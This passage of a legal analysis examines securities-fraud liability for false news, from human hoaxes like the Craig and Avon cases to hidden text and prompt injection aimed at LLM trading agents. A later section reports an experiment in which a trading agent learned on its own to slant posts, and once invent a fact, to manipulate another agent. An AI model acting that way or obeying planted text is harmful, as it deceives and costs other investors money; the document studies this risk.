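James Craig's case shows that a manipulator can be liable even if he trades badly. The SEC (2015) alleged that on 29 January 2013 he posed on Twitter as the research firm Muddy Waters and claimed that the Justice Department was investigating Audience, a technology company. His first tweet appeared at 11:44, but the shares did not begin to fall sharply until about 14:19. They dropped 28%, from $12.35 to $8.87, and a circuit breaker paused trading at 14:22. The real Muddy Waters called the tweets a hoax at 14:30, and within eight minutes the price had recovered to $12.28.

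The next day Craig posed as another research firm, Citron Research, and made false claims about a drug trial at Sarepta Therapeutics. Sarepta's shares fell 16% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Craig bought shares after each fall but missed the lowest prices, so he made about $9 on Audience and $88 on Sarepta. Other investors lost an estimated $1.5 million, more than 15,000 times his profit. In July he tweeted false claims about a third company, Intuitive Surgical, in one of the few documented hoaxes that drew no market reaction.

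After the first two hoaxes, Craig suggested from another account that only someone who profits can be liable for securities fraud, but Rule 10b-5 does not require profit. According to the SEC's *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig* (2019), he agreed to a permanent injunction against further violations and to pay $217, without admitting or denying the allegations. Prosecutors had also filed criminal charges in 2015, but the SEC's notice doesn't mention the outcome of that case.

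The false takeover offer for Avon in May 2015 came from Bulgaria. The SEC (2015) alleged that a trader there, Nedko Nedev, had been losing money on contracts tied to Avon's share price. He sold almost half of them after the false filing raised the price, and received about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have. Investigators compared trading around several hoaxes and connected him to two earlier ones, about a chocolate maker and an insurer. Three weeks after the Avon filing, a US court froze about $2 million in two brokerage accounts.

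In the third case, Robert Murray, a 24-year-old engineer in Virginia, spent $887 on options that would gain value if the share price of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, rose. The SEC (2017) alleged that he then filed a fake takeover bid for the company in its public database. The bid became public on 10 November 2016, and Fitbit's shares rose by more than 10% in 11 minutes. Murray sold his options for a profit of $3,118. He pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to two years in prison (SEC, *False EDGAR Filer Sentenced to Two Years in Prison*, 2018).

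Murray had read about the Avon case while preparing his own scheme, so the SEC's quick response to Nedev evidently didn't deter him. His trades made his intent easy to prove. He had never traded Fitbit in that account before, and his options were due to expire two days after he bought them.

### Atlas Trading and the limits of criminal fraud

Prosecutors had more trouble with eight social-media stock promoters, some of them linked to an online community called Atlas Trading. The indictment accused them of buying shares, promoting them to their followers and secretly selling them, for a total profit of $114 million. The trial judge dismissed the indictment in March 2024. He reasoned that the promoters had at most deprived their followers of useful information, which the Supreme Court had held in 2023 is not property under the fraud laws.

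An appeals court reinstated the charges in October 2025. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, wrote that the indictment alleged the followers had lost more than information, because they had paid money for the shares. It did not matter that the shares were worth the market price, because the Supreme Court had ruled earlier that year, in *Kousisis v. United States*, that fraud does not require the victim to end up poorer. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks the decision leaves open how a court should determine the "object" of a scheme.

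One of the eight defendants has pleaded guilty, and the others have denied the charges. According to *Case Status*, an account by the defendant PJ Matlock, no trial date had been set as of April 2026. Matlock argues that the posts described the promoters' trading positions and hopes for the price, and that none contained a false fact about a company. Prosecutors might reply that followers care a great deal whether a promoter who claims to be holding a share is actually selling it. No court has decided whether the posts were false or material.

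That dispute would not help someone who forged a takeover bid, which is plainly a false claim of fact about a company. It matters more for posts that are merely overenthusiastic, since an LLM trading agent may also respond to those. In June 2026 a jury convicted Andrew Left on 13 counts of securities fraud over his online commentary (Herzinger, Bondi and colleagues (2026), in *Activist Trader Andrew Left Found Guilty of Market Manipulation for Online Commentary*). Left published as Citron Research, the firm Craig had impersonated.

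### Is text that only a machine reads a deceptive statement?

Someone could hide a false claim in the code of an accurate news page, where only software will read it, as Rizvani and colleagues did in their experiments. A defendant could argue that every person who opened the page saw the truth, so nobody was deceived.

Two cryptocurrency cases give that defence some support. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an automated lending platform, after driving up the price of the tokens he used as security for his loans. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 the judge overturned all three convictions. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, the judge acquitted him of wire fraud because Eisenberg could not have made false representations to an automatic program. Prosecutors have appealed, and there seems to be no ruling yet.

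In the second case, prosecutors accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of stealing $25 million from trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. A jury could not reach a verdict in November 2025, and a judge acquitted them a year later, as Pearl (2026) reported in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million*. The brothers had sent false data to a relay, a program that passes on blocks of transactions. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the acquittal depended on a software bug, because the false data did not change what the relay did.

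Neither ruling fits planted news well. Eisenberg manipulated a price by trading, not by publishing a false story. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) adds that the judge considered Mango's design irrelevant to whether Eisenberg had manipulated prices on other platforms. The reasoning in the brothers' case could help a prosecutor. If false data is harmless because it changed nothing, hidden text that makes an agent sell would seem to matter, and the agent's logs could help show that the text caused the sale.

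A 2017 appeals court decision also supports treating a trick played on software as fraud. The court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a spoofer whose false orders misled high-speed trading firms, even though those firms' programs did much of the reacting. Rule 10b-5 covers schemes as well as statements. A prosecutor could argue that the person deceived is the agent's owner, just as a forged cheque deceives a bank even if a scanner reads it.

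In *SEC v. Dorozhko*, a 2009 case about a hacker, appeals judges thought that lying to a computer about one's identity was deceptive, but doubted whether merely exploiting a weakness in its code was. By that reasoning, a court might treat a hidden false claim about a company's profits as a lie. Lookalike letters seem closer to an exploited weakness, because the headline still makes no false claim. Prompt injection is even harder to classify, since an instruction is neither true nor false. Prosecutors might have to charge it as part of a scheme, or as a computer crime if someone broke into a website to plant the instruction.

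Britain's Fraud Act 2006 treats a false representation as made even if it goes only to a machine. The EU and UK market abuse regulations don't expressly require a human reader either, but no court appears to have applied them to hidden text.

### Is a claim material if only a model would believe it?

A visible claim can raise a similar problem. For example, a clumsy post about a merger could make thousands of AI agents buy, even though any person would ignore it. A similar idea predates LLMs. After the false Avon filing, some people joked that it could only have defrauded computers, according to Fortune (2015). No court had to decide whether they were right, because nobody contested the point at trial.

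In the Fitbit case, the SEC used the standard test of whether a reasonable investor would consider the false fact important. The merger post might fail that test because a reasonable investor wouldn't believe it. A strict human standard also protects satirists, who shouldn't face a fraud case merely because a model took a joke literally, sold, and moved the price.

On the other side, the post is about a merger, which is clearly important because it would change the value of the shares. Whether people find a claim credible is separate from whether it would matter if true, though courts sometimes consider both. A reasonable investor may also use an AI agent. Courts often treat a price movement as evidence of materiality.

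Prosecutors may find it easier to use wire fraud law. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court said a falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision-maker who receives it. The court also cited an older principle that a fact can be material if the speaker knows the recipient considers it important, even if a reasonable person would not. Someone who tested a false claim on popular models before posting it would have that knowledge. But a court would first have to accept that the recipient is the model, or its owner acting through it. No court appears to have done so for an LLM trading agent.

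### When the agent writes the falsehood

An AI agent could also be the source of misleading posts. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a trading agent that learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it decided how many shares to trade and picked a number from −1 to 1. Software converted the number into a mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, and a small language model wrote a social-media post in that mood. A second agent read the posts and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

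Both agents traded in a simulation that replayed five days of real orders for eight companies' shares and one fund. Byrd kept the posts offline to avoid committing securities fraud himself. The first agent was not told to manipulate anyone or what its chosen number did, but it learned to slant the posts so that it profited from the second agent's trades. Its average daily profit was about $803, 50% more than the $533 it made when it could not post. The second agent's losses grew by 14%.

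The 50% figure is imprecise. Profit fell for two of the nine securities, and results varied widely between runs. If the runs were independent, a rough calculation from Byrd's averages and standard deviations suggests that chance could produce a gap this large about one time in six. The second agent was also much easier to manipulate than a real market, because it never learned to distrust the posts. The experiment is stronger evidence that such behaviour can emerge without instructions than it is of how much the behaviour would earn.

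Most of the posts expressed slanted opinions, which raises the same problem as the Atlas Trading posts. But the language model also invented facts. One post falsely claimed that traders had sold 10,000 shares within minutes.

If such an agent posted publicly, it could not be liable, because software is not a legal person. The obvious candidate for liability is the owner, who controls the account, because the Supreme Court has defined the maker of a statement as whoever has ultimate authority over its content and publication. A regulator could argue that it is reckless to let a profit-seeking agent post about its own holdings without reviewing the posts. Byrd warned that the posts could break the law, so a professional firm that copied his design would struggle to claim that it did not know the risk.

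The owner could answer that recklessness under US law requires more than carelessness, because the owner must have known of the danger or it must have been so obvious that the owner had to be aware of it. A retail customer who only asked an agent to make money may have had no idea that it would post false claims. The company that supplied the language model is even further removed, since it usually won't know that its output will appear in a post about a share. The EU and UK test would be easier for a regulator to meet, because an owner who did not know about the posts may still be someone who ought to have known.

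Investigators can look for intent in the design of a conventional program. At Coscia's trial, the programmer who built his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer of a fixed algorithm had known. That approach works badly for a strategy the agent learned by itself, since no programmer described it. Better evidence would be the agent's goals and instructions, any warnings the owner received, and what the owner did next. An owner who notices that false posts are raising profits and leaves the agent running has a much weaker defence. No court appears to have decided such a case.

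### Is the operator a victim or negligent?

An owner whose agent trades on a fake is usually a victim. Fraud laws punish deceiving people, and being gullible is not an offence.

An operator that manages other people's money may be treated differently, because the SEC can penalise investment advisers who harm clients through negligence, without proving intent. To show negligence, the SEC could cite the published experiments on false news and protections that are easy to implement, such as a position cap. An adviser could reply that no standard yet defines adequate protection, that the strongest checks delay trades on true news, and that people fall for forgeries too.

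Other investors might also lose money when deceived agents move the price. They would probably find it hard to sue the agents' operators, since courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness.

If an operator's agent repeats the story, for example in a post or an alert to subscribers, then under EU or UK law the operator also risks becoming a distributor of false information, as Bloomberg was in the Vinci case. No court appears to have decided how much checking an operator must do before its agent trades or publishes.

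### Attackers abroad, and attackers who don't trade

US securities law can apply to a foreigner who plants false news about shares listed on a US exchange, but collecting a penalty or bringing the person to trial is harder. Nedev's case went unusually far because he used US brokerage accounts. Bulgarian police arrested him in March 2016 after a US grand jury indicted him, according to the SEC's *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case* (2016). OCCRP, a group of investigative journalists, reported that the US would seek his extradition.

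The civil case ended four years later, when the SEC (2020) obtained a $470,000 penalty against Nedev by default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant does not contest a case. Two companies that owned the frozen accounts agreed to pay $1 million in penalties. Freezing a foreign attacker's accounts early may therefore matter more than an arrest, but it works only if the attacker has money that a court can reach.

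Even an attacker's location within the US can undo a conviction. Eisenberg traded from Puerto Rico, and the judge overturned his commodities fraud and manipulation convictions because prosecutors had not shown enough connection to New York, where they had charged him.

Wire fraud is a poor fit for attackers who never trade. Prosecutors need not show that the victims lost anything, but they must show that the attacker aimed to obtain money or property, and a hoaxer who only wanted to cause panic may not have. Section 9(a)(4) would not apply to someone who was neither buying nor selling, unless that person was a broker or dealer.

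The SEC could still use Rule 10b-5, which does not require the speaker to trade or profit. It would have to connect the falsehood to securities trading and prove intent or recklessness, which would be fairly easy for a forged company announcement. For a political hoax like the AP tweet, the hackers could argue that they meant to frighten the public and gave no thought to investors. The SEC could reply that anyone would expect a report of an attack on the president to move share prices. The alleged AP hackers were not charged with market manipulation, so their case did not test that argument.
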